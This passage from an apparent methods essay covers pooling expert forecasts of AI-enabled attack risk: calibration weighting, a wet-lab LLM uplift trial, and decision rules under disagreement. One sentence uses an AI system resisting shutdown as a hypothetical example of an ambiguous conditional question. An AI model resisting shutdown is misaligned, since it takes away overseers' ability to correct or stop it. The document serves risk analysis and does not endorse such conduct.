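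The 5% figure was bound to be low, because people can't expect evidence to shift their estimates far in one direction on average. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%. The biosecurity scientists on the invented panel, at 0.2%, can see at most a 4% chance of moving to 5%. An analyst looking for a useful test should also ask how far each possible result would move each group, including results the group thinks are unlikely.

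Conditional questions can be ambiguous. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a law that regulates AI. The law might reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that something alarming had happened. Participants mostly seem to have taken such signals into account. People may also imagine different versions of the same event. If the question supposes that an AI system resists shutdown, a worried participant might picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic might picture a harmless technicality.

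The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Part of the original gap therefore came from the deadline in the question. Two fields that disagree about the chance of an attack next year might similarly agree about the next few decades, which an organiser would miss by asking only about next year.

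The groups still had deeper differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Such differences are a reason to keep the groups' models separate.

The organisers chose participants for their opinions, and most of the sceptics were generalists, so the exercise didn't test a disciplinary split. The estimates also date from just after the release of GPT-4, and the same people might give very different ones now. Still, eight weeks of work brought the groups only slightly closer, so an afternoon's discussion probably won't remove a disagreement of this kind.

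### Learning or deference

When a panel converges, the experts may have learned something or may simply have given way. Suppose each group on the invented panel moves halfway towards the other in log-odds after a discussion. Everyone now says 1.0%, the same result as pooling the log-odds with an equal vote per discipline. If they moved only to be agreeable, the discussion has pooled their estimates with weights that nobody chose, and the results no longer show the disagreement even though there was no new evidence.

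Some deference is sensible, such as when a biologist accepts a machine learning researcher's word about what an AI system can do. It is more worrying if the biologist also defers about laboratory work. Comparing each expert's estimates for each node before and after the discussion can show where they moved, and asking for a reason for each change can show why.

In the adversarial collaboration, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited policy responses to AI risk, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Only one cited a better understanding of an argument, which concerned how often other species died out after humans arose. An analyst who saw only the drop from 25% to 20% might wrongly attribute it to the discussion.

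Each group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would move their own estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI reached 5%. The median concerned participant would move to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but that wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to bow to social pressure, but they couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a few respected people could change the views of a whole field, so agreement within it may be much weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests.

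A lack of convergence is also hard to interpret. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior probabilities can't disagree if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Experts from two fields with different priors can therefore share everything they know and still reasonably disagree.

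Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that one reason is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is so distant that they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Consistent with this, participants who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Organisers of attack panels could run a similar check by asking experts in each discipline to predict the other's answers before revealing them.

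People can also learn from a disagreement without changing sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they now knew when each side's theory held. On an attack panel, a biologist might conclude that coaching is enough for some laboratory techniques but not for others. The biologist's overall estimate might hardly change, but the analyst could split the node by technique and ask experts from both fields about each one.

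## Whether past accuracy can set the weights

When experts still disagree after sharing their evidence, an analyst may want to give more weight to those who have been right more often. Nobody has a record of predicting large AI-enabled attacks, so the analyst has to score experts on other questions and assume that their accuracy carries over to AI risk. The best-known method, Roger Cooke's classical model, scores individuals, but an analyst can also compare groups, such as virologists and superforecasters, on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

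### How the classical model works

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe the method, which has six steps:

1. The analyst writes test questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will know them soon, and the experts don't.
2. For each question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them.
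3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well these probabilities fit the true answers.
4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets zero weight.
6. Everyone else's weight is their calibration score times their information score, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The analyst then uses these weights in a linear pool for the questions that matter.

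An expert's three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities p_k, and let s_k be the share of the N true answers that fell into interval k. Then:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k))

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

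The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range that covers all the experts' answers. If b_k is the share of that range in interval k, the score for one question is Σ p_k ln(p_k / b_k), and the analyst averages it over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, values of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Narrow ranges score well even if they miss the true value.

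The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten test questions.

| Invented expert | True answers below low value / low to middle / middle to high / above high value | Calibration | Information | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 4 / 4 / 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 85% |
| B | 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 3 / 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Expert A's ranges contained the truth eight times and expert B's six times. That difference of two makes B's calibration score one-eighth of A's, and B's narrower ranges make up for little of the gap.

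Suppose that, on the invented panel of twelve biosecurity scientists (0.2%) and four machine learning researchers (5%), every scientist has A's record and every researcher has B's. The machine learning researchers get 6% of the total weight, and the linear pool is about 0.5%. If the records are swapped, they get 65% and the pool is 3.3%. If everyone has the same record, each expert gets equal weight and the pool is 1.4% again, so performance weights don't remove the effect of headcount.

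A difference of two questions in ten can easily be luck. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting eight or more out of ten right, and a 35% chance of getting six or fewer. Having several experts in each field helps less than one might hope, because they can all miss the same question if its answer is surprising.

### The record against equal weights

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies from the Delft database. They scored each combined distribution by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights scored higher in all but one study.

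Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, reports similar results for 58 studies from 2006 to 2021. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the combined score in 53 studies, on information in 56 and on calibration in 45, so much of their advantage comes from narrower ranges. Two of the older and newer studies cover subjects close to AI misuse. On a panel of 13 information security experts, equal weights were slightly better calibrated (0.80 against 0.71) but much less informative. On a panel of 12 experts on biological agents, performance weights did better on both scores.

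All these comparisons make performance weights look better than they are, because they use the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Cooke reports that performance weights still did better on this test, with a p-value of about two in ten million across the studies.

Analysts can also test whether experts differ in skill at all. They shuffle the answers to each test question among the experts, which removes any lasting difference between them, and compare the resulting scores with the real panel's. The real scores were usually more uneven, but Cooke estimates that in a fifth to a quarter of the studies, depending on the measure, the differences between experts may have been only noise.

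Other researchers have been less impressed by the classical model. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a 2008 study by Clemen that found the model gave more informative but less well-calibrated results than equal weights. Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two performed about equally. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten questions can't establish whether someone is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke agrees that ten questions reveal only large differences, but replies that differences within panels are usually large.

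Performance weights have a good enough record to be preferred for measurable quantities when suitable test questions exist. But the studies score individuals on questions from one subject area, so they don't show that the method works for choosing between two disciplines.

### When one expert takes all the weight

In 15 of the 45 studies, a single expert received all the weight. This happens because the analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the test questions. According to Cooke, that typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

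One of the 15 was a study of property investment in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered test questions about office rents in four Dutch cities. One portfolio manager scored 0.33 for calibration and received all the weight. The two risk analysts scored 0.004 and 0.00006, so the combined estimate excluded their profession entirely.

The firm's actual rents became available a year later. Over all 31 questions, the chosen manager's calibration score was 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights, though equal weights gave middle values slightly closer to the true figures. The choice was also sensitive to individual test questions. When Cooke and Goossens removed the sixteen original test questions one at a time, the combined distribution changed in eight cases by about as much as the experts differed from one another.

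Cooke and Goossens answer the criticism by saying that giving an expert zero weight doesn't mean the expert's knowledge has no value, because other experts have already contributed it. That is plausible when everyone's ranges overlap, but not for the invented panel, where none of the biosecurity scientists holds a view close to the machine learning researchers'. If all four researchers fell below the cut-off, their account of the risk would disappear from the result.

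Cooke describes two gentler options: setting the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or setting it so low that everyone gets some weight. With a divided panel, it seems best to choose a low cut-off in advance and publish each field's total weight, so that readers can see whether any field has ended up with none.

Another alternative is to have the experts discuss their individual answers and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them, as in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with equal weights and the classical model while designing a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. However, this was one elicitation, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a group with two rival hypotheses may end up with two distributions.

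### A laboratory trial that surprised most forecasters

The best available comparison of groups on a question about AI and biology comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist would produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

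Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76), and so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.7 to 2.6). People with models also tended to get further through each task.

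The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the wet lab results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
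| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial's size, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They were about as wrong as the virologists about the group with models.

With so few successes, the observed rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 14% without models and 2% to 13% with them. The superforecasters' medians are inside the first interval and just outside the second, while the virologists' are far above both.

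### How firm the ranking is

Parry and colleagues ran four t-tests on the differences between groups, and none was significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | p = 0.179 | p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all the experts | p = 0.727 | p = 0.239 |

Even the lowest p-value is weak evidence, because it is the lowest of four. But a t-test compares averages, and a few extreme forecasts can obscure a difference in averages while barely affecting the medians.

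Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the forecasters, with some people appearing several times and others not at all. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems too strong, since up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order. The result is good evidence that virologists aren't better at this kind of forecast, and weaker evidence that they are worse.

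The ranking also depends on which part of the forecast is scored. The superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. Ratios of medians only roughly reflect what individuals believed, but Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks is also an increase of about a third. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do without AI, a question within their own field. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

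Risk models usually have separate nodes for the success rate without AI and the uplift from AI. Scoring the virologists only on their forecast for the group with AI models would reduce their influence on both nodes, even though their forecast of the uplift was at least as good as the superforecasters'. The survey also had no group of machine learning researchers, so an analyst can't use it to decide how to weight them against virologists.

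### Accurate forecasters and their risk estimates

The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, with a quarter of the forecasters below 0.005% and a quarter above 1%.

Parry and colleagues then picked the fifteen people who did best on the twelve trial questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median risk estimate was 0.18%. Giving these fifteen all the weight would lower the estimate by a factor of less than two, while the middle half of the whole panel's estimates spans a factor of 200. People who predicted the trial equally well still disagreed enormously about the risk.

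Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the most accurate.

The range of estimates also narrowed substantially, which Parry and colleagues attribute to panel members seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. The survey can't separate the two effects, so some of the agreement may be deference. An organiser could separate them by showing the trial results to the whole panel and the other members' forecasts to only half of it.

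The forecasters did regard the trial as relevant to the risk. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success rates thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk also depends on things the trial didn't test, such as how many people would try to cause an outbreak and how far it would spread.

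### What has changed since mid-2025

The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that need only a computer, and made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

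A forecaster can be right for the wrong reason, which matters if past accuracy sets the weights. Suppose a biologist accurately predicted a low success rate because they believed text can't teach hands-on skill. If bad advice from the models caused many of the failures, the accurate prediction is weaker evidence for the biologist's theory than the score suggests. The same theory could also lead to poor predictions next time if the models give better advice.

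In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers also cautions that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well participants use it. Many people are slow to learn to use AI well, and 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Trials may therefore understate what people could achieve with AI outside a trial.

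After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that the success rate with models would be 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts would make good test questions because they concern current models and the forecasters have already committed to their answers.

### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and domain experts.

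The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a significant difference. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Combining forecasts therefore made more than five times as much difference to accuracy as which group a forecaster came from.

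The similar averages conceal differences by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so more.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

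Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both subjects the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI but wrong for climate technology. An analyst would therefore give the experts more weight than the superforecasters if the weights were based on AI questions, but less if they were based on climate questions.

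Using several questions on one subject can also exaggerate the evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with equal weights on the two groups and updates them by Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian model averaging. The experts gave each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, giving the experts 98% of the weight. But all four results reflect the same fast improvement in language models. If they count as one piece of evidence, the experts' weight is between 68% and 79%, depending on which result is used.

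### From near-term questions to rare catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100.

This means that weighting the panel by accuracy would hardly change its estimates. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging catastrophes, but nobody can check that yet because the right answers aren't known. Together with the small difference in the laboratory survey, the result suggests that performance weights would do little to settle a dispute about catastrophic risk.

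More fundamentally, most test questions don't measure how well experts judge small probabilities. An expert can give well-calibrated ranges for office rents or success rates in a trial without being able to tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 1%. To check this directly, an analyst could ask the expert about many unlikely events. If the expert gave each a 0.2% chance and none happened, the analyst would need about 300 independent events to rule out a true rate of 1% at the usual 5% level. No panel will answer that many questions, and events such as different kinds of cyberattack wouldn't be independent.

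People who expect little to change also tend to score well on near-term questions. In the tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can keep an excellent record until the first large attack. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI results show how far off such predictions can be when a field moves fast.

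Accuracy on one node may not carry over to the others. Correctly predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is some evidence that a forecaster can estimate the share of people who could make a virus, but hardly any evidence that they can estimate the share who would want to. An analyst could use the trial scores only for the laboratory node, but that would break up each field's set of answers. The analyst could instead treat the scores as modest evidence about which field's full set of answers is right.

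### Test questions that favour neither field

Choosing the test questions influences a performance-weighted estimate as much as choosing the experts influences an equally weighted one. Suppose experts' 90% ranges contain the truth for nine in ten questions about their own field and five in ten about the other field. On a test with eight machine learning questions and two biology questions, the machine learning researchers would get about eight right on average and the biosecurity scientists about six. These scores match the records of experts A and B, so with the same information scores, the invented panel's estimate would be 3.3%. With eight biology questions and two machine learning questions, it would be 0.5%.

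If the test had five questions from each field, everyone would get about seven right and the combined estimate would be 1.4%. This would be fair to both fields but uninformative, because the test would show only that people know their own subjects.

Questions that require both kinds of knowledge, as the elicitation question does, are more useful. The laboratory trial is a good example, since forecasters had to judge both what the language models could do and what beginners could do with their advice. For a cyber panel, an organiser could ask how many students will complete a security exercise with a given AI system and how many will without one.

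Even joint questions can favour one side. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions they could answer at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A test made up of questions like these would favour people who expect a lot from AI, while one made up of laboratory tasks would favour sceptics. A fair test needs both, in proportions that match the steps of the attack.

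Cooke and Goossens advise against using general-knowledge questions to test experts, because the results don't predict how well experts do in their own field. The experts also need relevant knowledge to apply to the questions. In a study of space debris, the test questions asked how many pieces had entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied almost at random.

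Williams and colleagues report a preference for questions about future events over questions about past ones. This preference is especially important for AI, since experts may have read the results of any past trial, and machine learning researchers are more likely than other experts to have seen new benchmark scores. But good new results are expensive. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Organisers of risk panels would do better to collect forecasts for trials that others are already running.

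The organiser can guard against a biased test by asking each field to propose half the questions and letting the other field object before anyone answers. The report should give each field's score on each type of question, and recalculate the weights with each question left out in turn. If removing one question moves most of the weight from one field to the other, the test is too weak to justify favouring either field.

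Sometimes no suitable questions exist. Cooke and Goossens say that the analyst should then give up on performance weights. One alternative is a census, which describes the range of views in the expert community. Another is what they call political consensus, in which equal numbers of experts from each interested group get equal weight. On a panel split by discipline, this gives each discipline the same total weight.

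## When the method changes the decision

The choice of weights or formula matters only if it would lead someone to act differently. Some decisions depend on whether the estimate exceeds a fixed limit, and others on whether the expected harm outweighs the cost of preventing it. The same disagreement between experts can change one kind of decision but not the other.

### A limit of 1% a year

Some industries already have numerical limits on risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra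 safeguards.

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1% a year on the risk of the attack that the invented panel considered. The panel's twelve biosecurity scientists put the risk at 0.2%, and its four machine learning researchers put it at 5%. The table compares the combined estimates from earlier sections with the limit.

| Method | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all sixteen experts | 0.2% | Pass |
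| Log-odds pool, equal weight per person | 0.45% | Pass |
| Hierarchical model (τ = 1.5), midpoint | 0.96% | Pass |
| Log-odds pool, equal weight per discipline | 1.02% | Fail |
| Linear pool, equal weight per person | 1.4% | Fail |
| Hierarchical model (τ = 1.5), mean | 1.7% | Fail |
| Linear pool, equal weight per discipline | 2.6% | Fail |

The hierarchical model appears twice because its midpoint passes and its mean fails, although both describe the same distribution. If a regulator sets a limit without specifying the method and the summary figure, whoever does the calculation will choose them, and that may be the developer.

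The method can change the decision only when the limit lies between the two groups' estimates, because all these averages lie between them too. With a limit of 0.1% or 10%, every row of the table would lead to the same decision, so the weights wouldn't matter. A 1% limit could easily fall between the two groups' estimates in a real disagreement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' median estimate was below 1% at baseline and above 1% when the same experts assumed more capable AI systems.

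When the limit does fall between the groups' estimates, calculating the weight at which the pooled estimate crosses it helps. The linear pool exceeds the limit once machine learning researchers have more than a sixth of the weight, and the log-odds pool exceeds it once they have more than 49.5%. The regulator then has to judge only whether the right weight is above or below the figure for the chosen pool.

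The linear pool suits a limit on how often attacks happen. If many systems had the same split between experts, and the machine learning researchers were right about one quarter of the systems and the biosecurity scientists about the rest, attacks would occur at an average rate of 1.4% per system per year, the same as the linear pool. All these systems would pass under the log-odds pool of 0.45%, even though attacks would be more frequent than the limit allows. This argument works only if the weights are realistic probabilities that each group is right, which a headcount rarely provides.

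A regulator could also make the verdict less sensitive to the method by setting two limits, as the UK nuclear regulator does, with the upper limit a hundred times the lower. With limits in the same ratio, at 0.1% and 10%, every estimate in the table would fall between them, and the regulator would have to look at the reasons for the disagreement and the cost of reducing the risk.

The limit depends on what society would gain by accepting the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth from AI. Decision-makers who set a fixed limit make this tradeoff in advance, whereas those who use the rules below weigh the risk against the costs each time.

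### Three ways to choose between options

In this invented example, a successful attack would cost $100 billion. For the coming year, a regulator can let a company release an AI system as it is, require safeguards that cost $0.8 billion and halve the risk, or hold the system back, which removes the risk but costs $3 billion in lost benefits. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected damage from attacks, in billions of dollars.

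| Option | If the biosecurity scientists are right | If the machine learning researchers are right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Hold back | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The regulator could minimise expected loss by averaging the two columns, weighted by the probability that each group is right, and choosing the option with the lowest result. If the machine learning researchers have a 25% chance of being right, release is cheapest at an expected $1.4 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for safeguards and $3 billion for holding back. At 50%, safeguards are cheapest at $2.1 billion, compared with $2.6 billion for release and $3 billion for holding back.

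Safeguards remain the best choice for any probability from about 29% to 87.5%, so the regulator has no reason to argue about the exact weight within that range. Expected loss also gives a different answer from the 1% limit. The linear pool of 1.4% exceeds the limit, but safeguards at this price are worth buying only above 1.6%.

A more cautious regulator could act on the higher group's figure. In this example, that is the same as choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule that van der Ploeg (2017) traces to Abraham Wald in 1945. The worst results are $5 billion for release, $3.3 billion for safeguards and $3 billion for holding back, so the regulator would hold the system back even if it thought the machine learning researchers were probably wrong.

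The third rule, which van der Ploeg traces to Leonard Savage in 1954, is to minimise the largest regret. An option's regret is its cost minus that of the cheapest option, assuming a given group is right. If the biosecurity scientists are right, release costs least, at $0.2 billion, so holding back has a regret of $2.8 billion. If the machine learning researchers are right, holding back costs least, at $3 billion, so release has a regret of $2 billion. Safeguards have regrets of $0.7 billion in the first case and $0.3 billion in the second. Their largest regret is the smallest of the three options, so they are the best choice under this rule.

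*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the worst-case and regret rules, though the two rules agree only in special cases. The worst-case rule counts all losses, including those no option could avoid, while the regret rule counts only the losses a better choice would have prevented.

Climate researchers have found similar differences between the rules. Van der Ploeg and Rezai, in *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, compared several climate models, including one based on climate sceptics' views. The worst-case rule led to substantial caution and the regret rule to moderate caution. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) found that limiting warming to 2°C was consistent with some decision rules but not with expected utility, the usual one.

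An analyst who publishes only a pooled number takes this choice away from the regulator. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that with a single probability distribution, the worst-case and regret rules both reduce to maximising expected payoff. The two rules can lead to a different decision only if the analyst keeps the groups' estimates separate.

Several climate economists think the separate estimates are worth keeping. Heal and Millner (2015) suggest decision rules that accept probabilities of different quality without merging them into a summary distribution. *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis* proposes the regret rule because it is so hard to choose weights for rival climate models.

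But rules without weights give extreme estimates a lot of influence. If a seventeenth panellist said 50% and the regulator treated this as a third account of the risk, the largest regret would be $47 billion for release, $22.8 billion for safeguards and still $2.8 billion for holding back. The regret rule would switch from safeguards to holding the system back because of one person, while the worst-case rule already held it back. Minimising expected loss with equal weight per person would lead to safeguards instead of release, since the linear pool would rise to 4.3%.

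Expected loss is therefore the better rule when the regulator can defend a rough range of weights and the same option has the lowest expected loss across that range. The regret rule is a reasonable fallback when nobody can defend any weights, provided the regulator decides beforehand which accounts are credible enough to include. Acting on the higher figure is easiest to justify when caution costs little, but here it costs $3 billion.

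### Measures that both groups support

The groups sometimes recommend the same action despite their different estimates. Suppose screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost $30 million a year, and both groups agree that it would halve the remaining risk. If the company releases the system as it is, screening would prevent $100 million of expected damage by the biosecurity scientists' estimate and $2.5 billion by the machine learning researchers' estimate. Both figures exceed the cost of screening, so both groups would recommend it.

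The groups disagree about a measure that halves the risk only if it costs between $100 million and $2.5 billion. Both would accept a cheaper measure and reject a more expensive one. The safeguards in the earlier table cost $800 million, so the groups disagree about them.

Release with screening costs $0.13 billion if the biosecurity scientists are right and $2.53 billion if the machine learning researchers are. Both are less than the $3 billion cost of holding back, so even the machine learning researchers, whose estimate previously favoured holding back, should now prefer release with screening. The groups still disagree about whether to add the safeguards, but the largest possible regret from that choice is now $0.75 billion.

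Baker, Bosetti and Salo turn this idea into a general method in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*. One portfolio, or combination of measures, dominates another if it is preferable under every plausible set of beliefs. The analyst discards the dominated portfolios. Measures that appear in all the remaining portfolios are safe to adopt, and measures that appear in none are safe to reject. The method leaves at least one portfolio that is optimal under each of the usual decision rules, so people can start with the measures they agree on before choosing a rule.

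Baker and colleagues applied the method to government research on five low-carbon energy technologies. They took one probability distribution from each of three large elicitation projects and kept them separate instead of averaging them. A regulator could do the same with one distribution per discipline.

The method can't help if no measure appears in all the remaining portfolios. It also needs each group to estimate how well the measures work. If the biosecurity scientists thought screening would cut the risk by only a tenth, they would estimate its savings at $20 million and would no longer pay $30 million for it.

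### Nineteen experts on climate damage

The best-documented case of a disciplinary split affecting policy estimates concerns climate change. The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, a model that balances the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage from warming. Its damage function converts a rise in temperature into a percentage loss of world output. For the original version, Nordhaus used a personal estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 1.33%.

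In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), Nordhaus asked 19 experts for estimates, which differed enormously between disciplines, particularly between mainstream economists and natural scientists. According to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), the panel consisted of ten economists (including Nordhaus), four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Each expert gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090.

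One climate scientist refused to give numbers, amazed that economists would try to derive economic losses from a single global temperature. The other 18 experts' best guesses of the loss from 3°C of warming ranged from zero to 21% of world output.

Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, fitted a damage function to each discipline's answers. They assumed no damage without warming and drew a curve through each group's average best guesses for 3°C and 6°C by 2090. In the formulas, T is the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius.

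| Group | Fraction of world output lost | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 0.0231 × T^1.57 | 13% |
| Environmental economists | 0.0218 × T^1.01 | 6.6% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 0.0022 × T^1.87 | 1.7% |
| All 18 | 0.0067 × T^1.53 | 3.6% |

The natural scientists' figure is nearly eight times the mainstream economists'. The groups were even further apart on extreme outcomes. Keen and colleagues quote Nordhaus as writing that eight economists from outside environmental economics saw about a thirtieth as much potential for a calamity as the natural scientists did.

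These group averages come from very few people. The natural scientists' 13% is the average of two answers, 21% and 5%. The second-highest answer on the panel, 16.3%, came from an environmental economist, while the other two environmental economists answered 1.9% and 1.5%. Keen and colleagues infer that the panel's three answers above 3% came from its three climate scientists, but the individual answers don't support this.

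The permutation test still gives some evidence of a split. Of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 panelists, only two have an average as high as 13%, so the p-value is 1.3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap on this panel, but two people are too few to show what natural scientists in general believed.

### The trimmed mean

The individual answers also make it possible to compare pooling methods on a real panel.

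| Method | Loss of world output at 3°C |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, without the three highest and three lowest answers | 1.8% |
| Median | 1.9% |
| Mean | 3.6% |
| Equal weight for each of the three disciplines | about 7% |

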